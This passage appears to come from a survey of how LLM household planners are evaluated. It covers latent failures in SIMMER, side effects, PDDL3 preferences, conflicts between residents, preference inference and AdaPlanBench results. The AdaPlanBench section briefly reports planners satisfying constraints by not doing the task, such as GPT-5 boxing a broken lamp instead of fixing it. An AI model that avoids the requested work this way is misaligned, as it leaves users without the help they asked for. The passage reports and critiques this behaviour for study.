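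If every plan that reached the goal also ran in full, between 11% and 13% of each model's executable plans missed the goal. These figures are approximate because a plan can reach its goal and then fail on an unnecessary step. In VirtualHome, one weaker model had slightly more successful plans than executable ones.

So when a planner knows the goal conditions, an executable plan is usually successful. On the same assumption, blocked steps caused most of the failures of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and just under half of o1-preview's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on a precondition checker, but the tested goals consist of conditions such as "the apple is in the jar", and the test states don't record whether the apple is fit to eat.

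### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

Lu and colleagues built the kitchen benchmark SIMMER to detect latent failures, which spoil the result without blocking any step. In their main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. The plan meets every step's preconditions, and it would also pass a goal test that checked only for cooked chicken and sliced vegetables.

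SIMMER's executor, the program that runs the plans, finds these errors by tracking facts that most simulators leave out. Each of the 262 objects has fixed properties, such as being a protein, and changeable states, such as raw or dirty, which the 77 actions can alter. The executor checks a plan in two phases:

1. During the run, it checks each step's preconditions, records any violation as an immediate failure, and updates the state. If raw meat or an unwashed vegetable touches a surface, the surface becomes contaminated, and so does the next food that touches it.
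2. After the last step, it looks through the final state for food that is contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on. It records these as latent failures.

Cooking removes contamination that food picked up earlier in the run, so the executor waits until the end to check for failure.

The table compares the six models' ordinary (baseline) plans with the plans they wrote under self-critique and foresight simulation. In self-critique, the model corrects a draft against a checklist. In foresight simulation, it predicts each step's effects and checks for hazards before committing to the step. There were 100 tasks, so each figure is both a count and a percentage.

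| Model | Error-free plans: baseline / self-critique / foresight | Plans with latent failures: baseline / self-critique / foresight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 / 35 / 54 | 56 / 14 / 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 / 27 / 24 | 32 / 29 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 / 44 / 52 | 29 / 16 / 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 / 1 / 0 | 52 / 46 / 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 / 2 / 26 | 48 / 42 / 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 46 / 39 / 37 |

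At most 17% of any model's baseline plans were free of errors, and between 29% and 56% had latent failures. Some of these latent failures would never happen in a real kitchen, because the executor continues after a blocked step, whereas a robot would have stopped. The plans that ran in full are therefore more informative. GPT-5.4 wrote 26 of these, of which 13 were error-free and 13 had a latent failure. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 34, of which 17 had a latent failure. For these two models, a checker that looked only at preconditions would have passed as many plans with latent failures as error-free ones.

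Latent failures also differ in how much harm they do. Lu and colleagues call a failure irreversible if no later step can repair it. Washing the board does not help once the lettuce is contaminated, but a robot that forgot to salt a soup can still add the salt later. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in nearly twice as many plans as Claude Opus 4.6, but it had irreversible ones in 24 plans, compared with Claude's 28. An evaluator who cares mainly about irreversible harm, such as food poisoning, would therefore rank GPT-5.4 higher.

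The paper's headline result is that foresight cuts latent failures by up to 72%. That figure is for Claude, whose average fell from 1.06 to 0.30 latent failures per plan. The number of Claude's plans with at least one latent failure fell much less, from 29 to 20. Claude and GPT-5.4 also had more reasoning in the foresight runs. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 kept the same settings, and their latent failures per plan fell by about 26%. That is probably a fairer estimate of the prompt's own effect, at least for models like these.

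Naming the hazards seems to help most. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 use only the state-tracking part of the foresight prompt, latent failures stayed at about 1.1 per plan, but they fell to 0.55 when it used only the safety checks. Self-critique, whose checklist mentions raw meat, unwashed vegetables and stoves left on, left GPT-5.4 and Claude with slightly fewer spoiled plans than foresight did. Foresight's advantage for these two models was that it prevented more blocked steps.

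This fits the distinction between stated and intended goals. The baseline prompt asked for a dish and didn't mention hygiene, though anyone who asks for a salad intends it to be safe to eat. The models apparently knew much about food safety but often left it out of the plan until someone mentioned it. Another explanation is that the checklist covers almost the same items as the executor's final check, so it told the models part of what they would be tested on. A household robot could also use such a checklist, but it would cover only hazards that someone had thought of.

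The executor has the same limitation. It can find only hazards it has rules for, and its rules cover a single kitchen. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the object and action definitions from two worked examples, and people corrected them. Some rules are debatable. For instance, eggs start out dirty, so the planner is supposed to wash them before cracking them, which many home cooks never do. To test a robot that does laundry or tidies a bathroom, someone would have to build another model of similar size.

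SIMMER's check of the final result is also incomplete. In the published pseudocode, it covers contamination, cooking, washing and appliances, but not whether the robot made the dish. It would therefore miss a cake made without baking powder, which is one of the paper's own examples of a latent failure. Lu and colleagues gave a score of zero to a planning method that produced only two or three steps per task, so they evidently screened out trivial plans somehow. Still, "error-free" means only that the executor found no blocked step and no listed hazard. To show that a plan achieved its goal, an evaluator would need to add goal conditions for each recipe.

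### Missed goals and unwanted side effects

The contaminated salad and the stove left on are both latent failures, but of different kinds. The salad is a missed goal, because the resident wanted something edible. Leaving the stove on is a side effect, a change that the request never called for, even though the dish may be perfect. Lu and colleagues call errors like this post-goal neglect, and suggest that models concentrate on the main goal and omit the cleanup afterwards.

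Whether an error counts as a missed goal or a side effect depends on how the test is written. If "fridge is closed" is a goal condition, leaving the door open is a missed goal. Otherwise, it is a side effect, and a score based on goal conditions will ignore it. Evaluators can't add a condition for every possible side effect, because a robot can break, move or dirty almost anything in the house.

Most goal tests don't penalize side effects. In PARTNR, the simulated agents sometimes moved objects that had nothing to do with the task. This lowers percent complete only if it undoes one of the task's propositions. Chang and colleagues measured it separately, as the share of successful actions that brought no progress, which was 9% for people doing the tasks alone. But this share measures wasted effort, so it counts a harmless detour the same as moving someone's keys.

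A simulator can produce a complete list of side effects by comparing the first state with the last and removing the changes that the goal required. The list for plan D would include the robot's new position next to the fridge, which nobody minds. The list for plan C would include milk on the medicine shelf. The simulator can't identify which of these changes the housemate would object to unless someone has specified whose shelf that is.

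## Preference alignment: what it means for a plan to suit people

Plan C leaves the milk on the shelf that a housemate uses for medicine. If the housemate moved out, nobody would mind the same plan. Preference alignment is therefore a relation between a plan and particular people, so an evaluator can't assess it without knowing who they are.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey that covers software agents in general, express this by adding the user to the rule by which an agent picks its next action:

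π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*ᵤ)

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state of the environment, *h* is the agent's internal state, and *p*ᵤ is the agent's record of user *u*'s preferences. Two users who make the same request can therefore get different plans.

In a shared home, the person who makes the request is often not the only one affected. *RobotValues* sensibly requires each of its scenarios to list everyone whom the robot's decision materially affects, but not people who merely live in the home. For plan C, the list includes the housemate, even if she is at work when someone else asks the robot to put the milk away.

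A plan passes the test if everyone on the list would accept it, even if it isn't everyone's favourite. For example, someone who would rather keep the milk on a shelf may still be content with plan D.

### Taste, house rules, shared norms and safety

Researchers use "preference" for at least four different things. A taste is what one person wants, such as apples washed but not cut. A household sets house rules for everyone who lives there. A shared norm, such as not going through other people's belongings, holds in most homes without anyone stating it. Safety means avoiding harm, whether or not anyone objects to it.

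Plan C could be wrong in all four ways. The housemate may dislike having food next to her pills. The residents may have agreed that nothing else goes on that shelf. Even without an agreement, most people would think it rude to put things on a shelf that someone else is clearly using. The plan is also unsafe if the carton leaks onto the medicine or hides a box she needs in a hurry.

Objections to a plan differ in who can waive them. The housemate can waive her own taste, and she can let others use her shelf without changing the general norm. Changing a house rule takes the household's agreement. No one can waive the objection to a leaking carton, because permission doesn't make it safe.

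A planner can also respect a house rule by accident. If it keeps milk off the medicine shelf, it may have followed the rule, or it may only have learned from its training text that people store food and medicine apart. To separate these explanations, *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, reversed the relevant rules and the scoring in 57 cases where a model had passed an episode under the original rules. The models passed 56 of the 57 again, so in these cases they were following the rules they had been given. But the cases came from only 11 episodes and included only earlier successes, so the result doesn't show how often models follow house rules overall.

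A fair test of shared norms has to leave the norm out of the prompt. *NormAct* (2026) gives the planner a view of the scene and an ordinary goal, then scores separately whether it achieves the goal and whether it follows the unstated norm. The norms include turning off taps, returning shared objects and staying out of private rooms.

### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A hard constraint excludes a plan, however good the plan is otherwise. A soft preference only makes a plan better or worse than the others. Suppose Π is the set of plans that run and achieve the goal, and *H* is the set of hard constraints. The plans left are

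Π_H = {π in Π : π satisfies every constraint in *H*}

and the best of them has the lowest cost:

cost(π) = *w*₁*v*₁(π) + *w*₂*v*₂(π) + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ(π)

where *v*ᵢ(π) is the number of times the plan violates preference *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the penalty for each violation.

Gerevini and Long (*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, 2006) added preferences and soft constraints to the planning language PDDL. The constraints use operators such as `always`, `sometime` and `at-most-once`, and apply to the whole sequence of states in a plan. They can therefore rule out a plan that briefly puts the milk on the medicine shelf, which a test of the final state would miss.

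Labelling a condition as a `preference` means that failing it never makes the plan invalid. The expression `is-violated` counts the failures of each preference, and a formula called the plan metric multiplies each count by that preference's penalty and adds the results. In one example, three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third has a total penalty of 11, while one that violates the second and third has a total of 6, so the second plan is better.

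The number of violations depends on how the preference is written. Gerevini and Long use the example of wanting every tourist to visit Paris. A single preference about the whole group gives one violation no matter how many tourists miss Paris, while a separate preference for each tourist gives one violation per tourist who misses it. Similarly, when a robot puts away a bag of shopping, "no food on the medicine shelf" could be violated once in total or once for each misplaced item. This version of the language also has no measure of how badly a preference is violated, so milk that touches the shelf for two seconds counts the same as milk left there overnight.

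Safety requirements usually belong among the hard constraints. Gerevini and Long suggest treating legal requirements and operating procedures the same way, and a firm house rule is similar. Tastes are usually soft constraints. Norms are harder to classify because people break them for good reasons. For example, a robot should interrupt a conversation if a pan is on fire.

Too many hard constraints can rule out every plan. If the medicine shelf has the only free space in the fridge, Π_H is empty and the robot should ask someone what to do. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats every user preference in its household tasks as a hard constraint, which makes scoring simple. To keep the tasks solvable, it excludes contradictory sets of preferences, such as a user disliking both quiet and noisy places. That is reasonable for a single imaginary user, but the preferences of real people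 who share a kitchen can easily conflict.

### Two residents who disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben share the home with the housemate who keeps medicine in the fridge, and they haven't agreed where the milk goes. Ana wants it within easy reach, while Ben wants it kept out of the fridge door, which he thinks is too warm. Both would rather the robot left last night's leftovers alone.

Plan D still puts the milk in the door. Plan F puts it at the back of the main shelf. Plan G moves the leftovers to a lower shelf and puts the milk at the front of the main shelf. Ana gives a penalty of 6 to milk that is hard to reach and 3 to moving the leftovers. Ben gives 4 to milk in the door and 3 to moving the leftovers. With their penalties added together, the problem looks like this in PDDL3:

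```
(:constraints (and
  (always (not (on milk medicine-shelf)))
  (preference reach (at end (easy-to-reach milk)))
  (preference cold  (at end (not (in milk fridge-door))))
  (preference still (always (on leftovers main-shelf)))))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 6 (is-violated reach))
                     (* 4 (is-violated cold))
                     (* 6 (is-violated still))))
```

| Plan | Ana's penalty | Ben's penalty | Total | Larger of the two |
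|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (medicine shelf) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (fridge door) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F (back of main shelf) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| G (front of main shelf, leftovers moved) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Plan C has no penalty, because the medicine shelf is cold and easy to reach and has room for the milk. Ana and Ben would both be happy with it. Only the hard constraint in the second line rules it out, since the penalties don't include the housemate's preferences.

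The choice among the other three depends on how the evaluator combines the two people's penalties. Adding the penalties favours plan D. Keeping the larger penalty as small as possible favours plan G. If Ben made the request and the robot puts the requester first, it should choose plan F. These rules reflect different ideas of fairness, and in PDDL3 whoever writes the metric chooses between them.

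Adding the penalties also assumes that Ana and Ben use the same scale, so Ben could change the result in his favor by exaggerating. If he doubled all his numbers, the totals for D, F and G would be 8, 6 and 9, and plan F would win, although he would still rank the plans in the same order.

Penalties can be hard to set even for one person. Gerevini and Long point out that if a constraint must always matter more than speed, its penalty has to exceed the cost of any possible delay, which the user may not know. Their solution is to minimise

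(violations of the constraint) + (1 − 1 ÷ total time)

For any plan that takes at least one unit of time, the second part stays between 0 and 1, so a single violation always outweighs a delay. But this fixes in advance which consideration comes first, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about.

*Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* compares plans on basic desires without assigning numbers. A plan that satisfies a desire ranks above one that doesn't, and two plans that both satisfy it or both fail it rank equally. Nobody has to choose a penalty, but the order of the desires now matters. Plan G satisfies Ana's wish for easy reach and Ben's wish for cold milk but not the wish to leave the leftovers alone, so whether it wins depends on which of these desires come first.

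Some systems settle such conflicts with an arbitrary rule. In *MAP* (2025), which studies personalization for several users at once, the prompt for a care robot includes a rule to serve residents in alphabetical order when their preferences or schedules conflict. In this home, Ana would always come before Ben. The rule is predictable, but Ben has no reason to accept it. The paper's smart-home scenario has a better starting point, because the roommates have already agreed on a normal temperature that can serve as the default when their preferences conflict.

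Some conflicts can't be resolved by a default. *COMMET* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple in the sink while someone is washing their hands there. The robot could wait, ask or put the apple down somewhere else, and the best choice depends on the people and on how urgent the task is.

### What counts as evidence of a preference

In the example, Ana and Ben's preferences were known. In practice, evaluators have to infer them from what people say, what they do at home, which of two plans they choose and how they rate the outcome.

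People's statements are the most direct evidence of their preferences, and the only practical evidence of a rule that nobody has yet had a chance to follow or break. Xu, Chen and colleagues describe explicit preferences as often highly informative but sparse. A resident may not think to say that a shelf is only for medicine until something else ends up on it. People also leave out exceptions, so "never move my things" probably doesn't cover a bag left on a hot stove.

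A planner can fill some of these gaps from a user's past behaviour, without asking questions. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested how well models do this in simulated scenes. They gave each model three unlabelled demonstrations of what a user had done before, then a vague new request such as "prepare an apple". They scored each plan by how many steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the reference plan. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which received the demonstrations as text records and so didn't have to interpret video.

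| How GPT-5.5 planned | Error on storage and handling preferences | Error on ordering preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| After writing down the preference it inferred | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| With the true preference supplied | 0.14 | 9.77 |

For storage and handling, the model planned almost perfectly when it had the true preference, so most of its error came from inferring that preference. For ordering, most of the error remained even with the true preference. Some of that remaining error may be harmless, since the score compares each plan with a single reference.

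Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to preferences. Ben may put the milk in the door every day only because the shelves are full. A demonstration usually contains several regularities, and only some of them matter to the person. The robot may also miss part of what happened. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) used a small wheeled robot in a living room and includes an image from the robot's camera, taken at an unusual angle with the view partly blocked.

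People can easily choose between two plans without putting numbers on their preferences. Choosing also forces them to make a trade-off, unlike listing their wishes. But they usually choose before either plan has run, so they have to imagine the consequences. Their choice also doesn't show how strongly they prefer one plan, or whether they would accept either.

A rating given after the task can reflect things nobody foresaw, such as the noise the robot made. But a single number can combine several judgments, so three stars for plan D could mean that Ben dislikes milk in the door or that the robot took ten minutes. The rating also won't reflect a failure the rater didn't notice.

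### Liking a plan and benefiting from it

People often pick plans that don't help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with Planorama, a website where 126 users answered 300 maths and trivia questions. Language models had written two step-by-step plans for each question, and users could pick the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then followed one of the two plans, chosen at random, with a calculator or web search to help. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

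Balepur and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could estimate from users' accuracy and speed which plan in each pair was more helpful, adjusting for differences in skill. The plan most users preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of this could be noise. Each plan had only about seven executions on average, so the estimates of which plan was more helpful must sometimes be wrong, which would pull the agreement towards 50%. But in another comparison that doesn't have this problem, users did about equally well whether they were randomly assigned the plan they had picked or the other one. If they could tell which plan would help them, those who got their choice should have done better.

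Users tended to pick shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Brevity helped somewhat in trivia, but none of the features the researchers measured predicted which maths plans were helpful. Some flaws appeared only when someone tried the plan. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by a team called the Auckland Aces. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one user tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two smaller searches, got the answer right.

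These users were predicting which plan would work, and they could be wrong. If Ana simply likes having the milk in the door, no experiment can show that she is mistaken. Planorama is therefore a good reason not to treat a resident's choice between two written plans as evidence that the chosen plan will succeed, but a much weaker reason not to use such choices to measure taste.

Ratings given afterwards can be just as uninformative about success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The raters didn't know whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The researchers checked that separately, mainly by comparing database records with the correct result. The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%).

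Conversations rated satisfactory failed about as often as those in the sample as a whole, where the failure rate was 57.3%. Only 40 conversations were rated satisfactory, so their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 73%, and a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. However, the correlation across all 150 conversations was also weak and slightly negative, at −0.15. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness predicted success no better.

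One agent in the study was limited to six steps per conversation, so it never finished the task. Its average satisfaction rating was still 4.6 out of 7, higher than that of seven of the eight versions that worked properly, presumably because each of its messages seemed helpful.

Neither study used robots, so the percentages don't carry over to household plans. Unlike the panel in *GAUGE*, residents can open the fridge and see whether the milk is there, so their ratings are probably more informative about visible results. They are likely to be much less informative about latent failures, since a salad made on a contaminated cutting board looks and tastes normal.

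A resident who reads a plan before the robot moves is more like the users in Planorama, and could be misled by a short, tidy plan in the same way. But those users carried out the plans themselves, and most of the failures that Balepur and colleagues examined happened because users carried out correct steps badly, whereas a robot would make different mistakes.

It therefore makes sense to ask residents about what they are best placed to know. Ben can say whether he minds milk in the door, and the housemate whether she minds it on her shelf. Evaluators should use a simulator or check the fridge to establish whether the plan worked.

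## How preference alignment has been measured in household tasks

Asking residents where they want every object in hundreds of test homes would be expensive, and simulated homes have no residents to ask. Researchers have therefore collected preferences from annotators, written them themselves or had language models generate them. Both the source of the preferences and the way the planner learns about them affect what a score means.

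### Where annotators say objects belong

In Housekeep, a simulated tidying benchmark from 2022, the robot has to explore a house, find the objects that are out of place without being told which they are, and put them where they belong. Each object's list of correct places comes from human annotators' answers about their preferences.

Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Personalize*, trained a planner on this data in four simulated houses. The training had three steps:

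1. A program that knows the correct places writes example plans for 10 tasks in a house. Each plan either explores the rooms or moves one object. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on these examples, which they call imitation learning.
2. The fine-tuned planner attempts 20 other tasks in the same house. The researchers keep only the plans that put an object in a correct place, and fine-tune the planner on those.
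3. They repeat the second step once.

They then tested the planner on five new tasks per house, with five runs of each. The score is

success = (objects in a correct place at the end − objects in a correct place at the start) ÷ (misplaced objects at the start)

A robot that does nothing scores 0%, and one that leaves the house untidier gets a negative score.

| House | Before training | After imitation learning | After two rounds of self-training |
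|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6% | 17.6% | 29.6% |
| 2 | −9.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| 3 | −4.0% | 24.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 | −30.2% | 25.7% | 20.4% |

The paper reports a gain of more than 30% over existing planners, meaning percentage points. The trained planner scored 33 to 51 points higher than the same planner before training. But none of the three untrained planners in the study scored above zero on the test tasks in any house, so a robot that stayed still would have done at least as well. The trained planner scored 20 to 43 points higher than that robot would have.

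Housekeep's success score also mixes goal achievement with preference alignment. The instruction is to put misplaced objects in correct places, and the annotators' preferences define "correct", so a planner can achieve the goal only by matching those preferences. A low score could mean that the planner chose places the annotators rejected, that it never found the objects, or that its steps failed. In the milk example, an evaluator can check separately whether the milk is in the fridge and whether it is on a shelf the residents accept.

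Suppose five of seven objects are misplaced. One planner puts two of them away correctly and runs out of time. Another puts three away correctly but also moves a correctly placed object to a wrong place. Both score 40%, although only the second made a placement the annotators would object to.

Han and colleagues say that imitation learning made more steps executable, helped the planner read the scene description and taught it some preferences. Executability stayed high during self-training, so the change from that stage is a better estimate of what the planner learned about placement. Self-training added 12, 13 and 19 points in the first three houses and subtracted 5 in the fourth.

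Even this estimate may partly reflect how much the robot did. In the third house, the average number of different placements per task rose from 2.3 to 9.5 after the first round of self-training. A planner that moves more objects can place more of them correctly without choosing locations any more accurately. It would help to also report the share of placements that were correct.

The researchers also trained the planner in one house and tested it in another. After training in the fourth house, it scored 42.4% in the third, almost the same as the 43.3% it scored after training in the third house itself. This transfer is useful for a tidying robot, but it is weak evidence of personalization. The paper gives the example of one household that wants a coffee mug on the dining table and another that wants it in a cabinet. If the houses had residents with such different habits, training in one should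 not have worked so well in the other. The planner probably learned what people in general consider tidy.

### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Preference-based Planning, the benchmark in *Inferring the Unspoken*, better separates the goal from the preference. Xu and colleagues found that every language model they tested addressed the literal request in more than 95% of its plans. Most of the remaining error should therefore concern how the user wanted the task done.

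The benchmark has 290 preferences: 75 about single actions, such as filling a cup halfway, 135 about storage and handling, and 80 about the order of tasks. The main experiments use the last two groups. There are 5,000 tests in 50 simulated scenes.

Software, not people, produced the three demonstrations given to the model in each test. A program picked a preference from the list, then a scene and some objects, and a rule-based planner acted out the preference. In the dataset's documentation, Xu and colleagues answer "No" to a standard question about whether the data relate to people.

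In one study, researchers compared each plan with a reference and also measured how often a model could name the user's preference before planning. They then removed the demonstrations to see how much the model could guess without them.

| Model and input | Storage and handling, with / without demonstrations | Ordering, with / without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text records | 92.5% / 82.0% | 78.0% / 18.7% |
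| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63.3% / 31.9% | 52.1% / 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 named 82% of the storage and handling preferences of users whose behaviour it had never seen. Many of these preferences must be conventional, like keeping fruit in the fridge, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can learn one person's habits. The ordering preferences are a much better test, because models could rarely guess them.

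Video made the task harder, especially when the scene changed. Working from video, Gemini 3.1 Pro named 68% of ordering preferences when the demonstrations and the new request shared a room and its objects, but 52% when they didn't. GPT-5.5, which read text records, fell from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues suggest that models working from video partly learn the look of the room instead of the user's rule. A household robot would also have to find the three relevant episodes among weeks of other behaviour, which the benchmark doesn't test.

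Newer models have not made much difference to the plans themselves. When the older GPT-4.1 wrote down the inferred preference before planning, its plans for storage and handling averaged 2.26 edits from the reference, slightly closer than GPT-5.5's. Its error on ordering was 14.19 edits, less than two more than GPT-5.5's, and the reference plans averaged about 36 steps.

Behaviour can also show whether a person wants help with a task at all. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, built a system that watches and listens to a user, and has a vision-language model rate the physical and mental demands of each task, such as walking or remembering. A classifier then learns to distinguish the tasks the user does alone from those they ask the robot to do. When the user makes a vague request, the system proposes several tasks and ranks them by

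score = relevance to the situation × predicted preference for help

Suppose Ben says "help me with the shopping". Putting the milk in the fridge might have a relevance of 0.9 and a preference score of 0.3, which multiply to 0.27. Carrying a heavy bag might have a relevance of 0.6 and a preference score of 0.8, which multiply to 0.48. The robot would then offer to carry the bag first, and Ben would make the final choice.

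This method doesn't require users to demonstrate tasks for the robot, which is an advantage for people with limited mobility. Aliasghari and Nejat implemented it for physical help at home and for a university reception desk, and report that personalization can make the suggestions match the demands of a user's earlier requests. But past requests, like other behaviour, can be misleading. For example, Ben may put the milk away himself only because the robot was too slow last time. His housemates may also object to a robot that records conversations in the kitchen.

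### Preferences learned from corrections

A robot can also learn preferences from a person's corrections. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called In-Context Learning from Human Feedback (ICLHF). The user either states a preference or rearranges the objects. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises the preference in words and uses it in later plans. When the stored preferences no longer fit in the prompt, the model condenses them into more general ones.

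A separate program turns the plan into exact positions and reports collisions, so the planner can revise an arrangement that doesn't fit. In Li and colleagues' tests of placing three to five items on a dining table, the program avoided collisions in every case, while an earlier method in which a language model chose the positions avoided them in 57%.

Preferences can make the physical problem easier or harder. If a user wants everything flat on the table, the robot doesn't have to stack anything, but if the user wants everything from the car in a single container, far fewer arrangements will work.

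The benchmark covers 15 activities, such as tidying and unpacking, in 22 scenarios. The researchers supplied a default preference for each type of task. Participants rated an image of the final scene from 0 to 10 for how well it matched that preference, and the researchers averaged this rating with a score computed from features of the arrangement. Participants were therefore judging whether the robot had followed someone else's instruction, and could give a neat row of flat objects 10 out of 10 even if they would dislike it on their own table.

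In one set of simulated table-tidying tests, researchers removed the preference-learning material from the prompt to see what difference it made. The tests used either plain boxes and cylinders or everyday items.

| Objects | Similarity of learned to true preference, with / without | Score for applying it in new scenes, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | 0.95 / 0.47 | 85.5 / 66.7 |
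| Everyday items | 0.86 / 0.39 | 93.3 / 89.0 |

With everyday items, the planner without this material described the preference badly but scored nearly as well in new scenes as the planner with it. One likely reason is that the preference was to avoid stacking identical objects, which a planner could easily do by accident. The score in new scenes is therefore a weak test of whether a planner has learned a preference like this one.

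Li and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot arm. The arm first tidied a table without regard to preferences, then changed the arrangement after a person stated some preferences, and finally applied those preferences to a new set of objects. The pictures in the paper indicate that the method can run on a real arm, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate, so readers can't tell how often it works.

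### Objections that appear only when a plan violates them

AdaPlanBench simulates a resident who mentions a preference only when a plan goes against it. Liu and colleagues used it to test planners on 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. The benchmark uses only text, so planners write a list of steps, but no robot carries them out.

Language models generated the constraints in four steps:

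1. Three models write several plans for the task.
2. A model lists the tools in these plans and turns them into constraints. A world constraint removes a tool, for example because there is no iron at home. A user constraint objects to a property of the tool, such as the high heat it generates.
3. The three models write new plans that respect these constraints, and the new plans lead to more constraints.
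4. GPT-5.4 removes constraints that are too vague, contradict each other or rule out a solution known from the original dataset.

In the main test, each task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. The planner sees none of them at first. It proposes a plan, and GPT-5.4 checks it against the full list. A simulated user, a language model playing the resident, then tells the planner which constraints the plan violated. If the plan violated both kinds, the simulated user mentions only the world constraints at first and the user constraints later.

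The exchange ends when a plan violates no constraints or after 20 turns. It also ends early if the planner goes two turns in a row without violating a new constraint, because this usually means it is repeating known mistakes.

Three other models also rate each plan from 1 to 5. The paper's main ratings are:

- tool-use feasibility, or whether a household would have the tools
- physical plausibility, or whether the tools would have the claimed effect
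- effectiveness, or whether the plan would accomplish the task
- safety, or whether it avoids harm to people.

A task counts towards accuracy only if the final plan violates no constraint and the three judges' average score is at least 4 on every rating. The appendix describes four more ratings, for the order of steps, concreteness, awareness of consequences and independence from outside help. It isn't clear whether a plan must also average at least 4 on these.

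| Model | Satisfied all constraints | Accuracy | Average effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% | 4.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.34% | 61.89% | 4.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.23% | 43.32% | 4.00 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.75% | 42.35% | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.97% | 35.53% | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% | 4.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.71% | 29.32% | 3.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.13% | 17.92% | 3.09 |
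| Qwen3 14B | 73.62% | 17.26% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.35% | 14.38% | 2.96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints most often, but its accuracy was about half of GPT-5's. In 57% of the tasks, its final plan satisfied every constraint but failed a quality rating. Of its plans that satisfied the constraints, 38% passed the quality ratings, compared with 76% of GPT-5's.

A planner can stop violating constraints by giving up every tool that works, but it then fails at the task. Asked to unclog a toilet, Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually proposed filling the bowl with ice cubes and flushing to push the clog through, which would do very little because ice floats. GPT-5 sometimes had the same problem. Asked to fix a lamp with damaged wiring, it planned to bag the plug, label it as unsafe and put the lamp away in a box. This plan is safe and nobody would object to any of its steps, but it doesn't fix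 the lamp.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low accuracy is compatible with its average effectiveness rating of 4.06, because many individual plans can still score below 4, and a plan fails if even one of its ratings is too low. The model's lowest average among the eight ratings was 3.68, for awareness of consequences such as damage to the surroundings, while GPT-5 averaged 4.76. If the pass rule covers all eight ratings, this gap probably explains a good part of the difference in accuracy between the two models.

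The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. With a minimum rating of 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy would be 68.73% and GPT-5's would be 84.69%. With a minimum of 5, they would be 3.26% and 14.66%. The 34.53% figure is therefore partly a result of the cut-off Liu and colleagues chose, although GPT-5 scores well above Gemini 3.1 Pro at every cut-off they tried.

Listing all the revealed constraints in the prompt at every turn typically raised the share of plans that satisfied them by 5 to 15 points, but it raised accuracy by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. This suggests that forgetting what the user had said was not the main problem.

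Telling the planners which quality ratings they had failed raised accuracy by around 10 points, but it also made them violate constraints they had previously satisfied. The share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The planners had difficulty repairing these plans while still meeting the preferences.

In separate tests, user constraints caused more trouble than world constraints, probably because a single user constraint can rule out several tools. A dislike of heat, for example, rules out the iron, the hair dryer and the kettle, while a missing iron rules out only one tool.

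### How people checked the model judges

The researchers checked the two kinds of judgement separately. For constraint violations, they compared GPT-5.4's list of violated constraints with the majority labels of human annotators on 166 turns from 30 exchanges. The lists matched exactly in 149 turns (89.76%) and differed by at most one constraint in 161. This is good agreement, though missing one constraint is enough for a bad plan to be accepted.

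For the quality ratings, eight annotators with PhD-level training each reviewed 30 final plans, 240 in total. On six of the eight ratings, the human score matched the judges' average exactly in at least 60% of cases. Across all ratings, the two were within one point of each other in more than 80% of cases.

Agreement was weaker on the ratings for physical plausibility and effectiveness. These ratings cover whether the ice cubes would work and whether anyone has fixed the lamp, so the check is weakest where the difference between what people prefer and what a plan achieves matters most. A one-point difference can also turn a pass into a fail when the cut-off is 4. Only one person reviewed each plan, so the study can't measure how often people would have disagreed.

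### Stand-ins for residents

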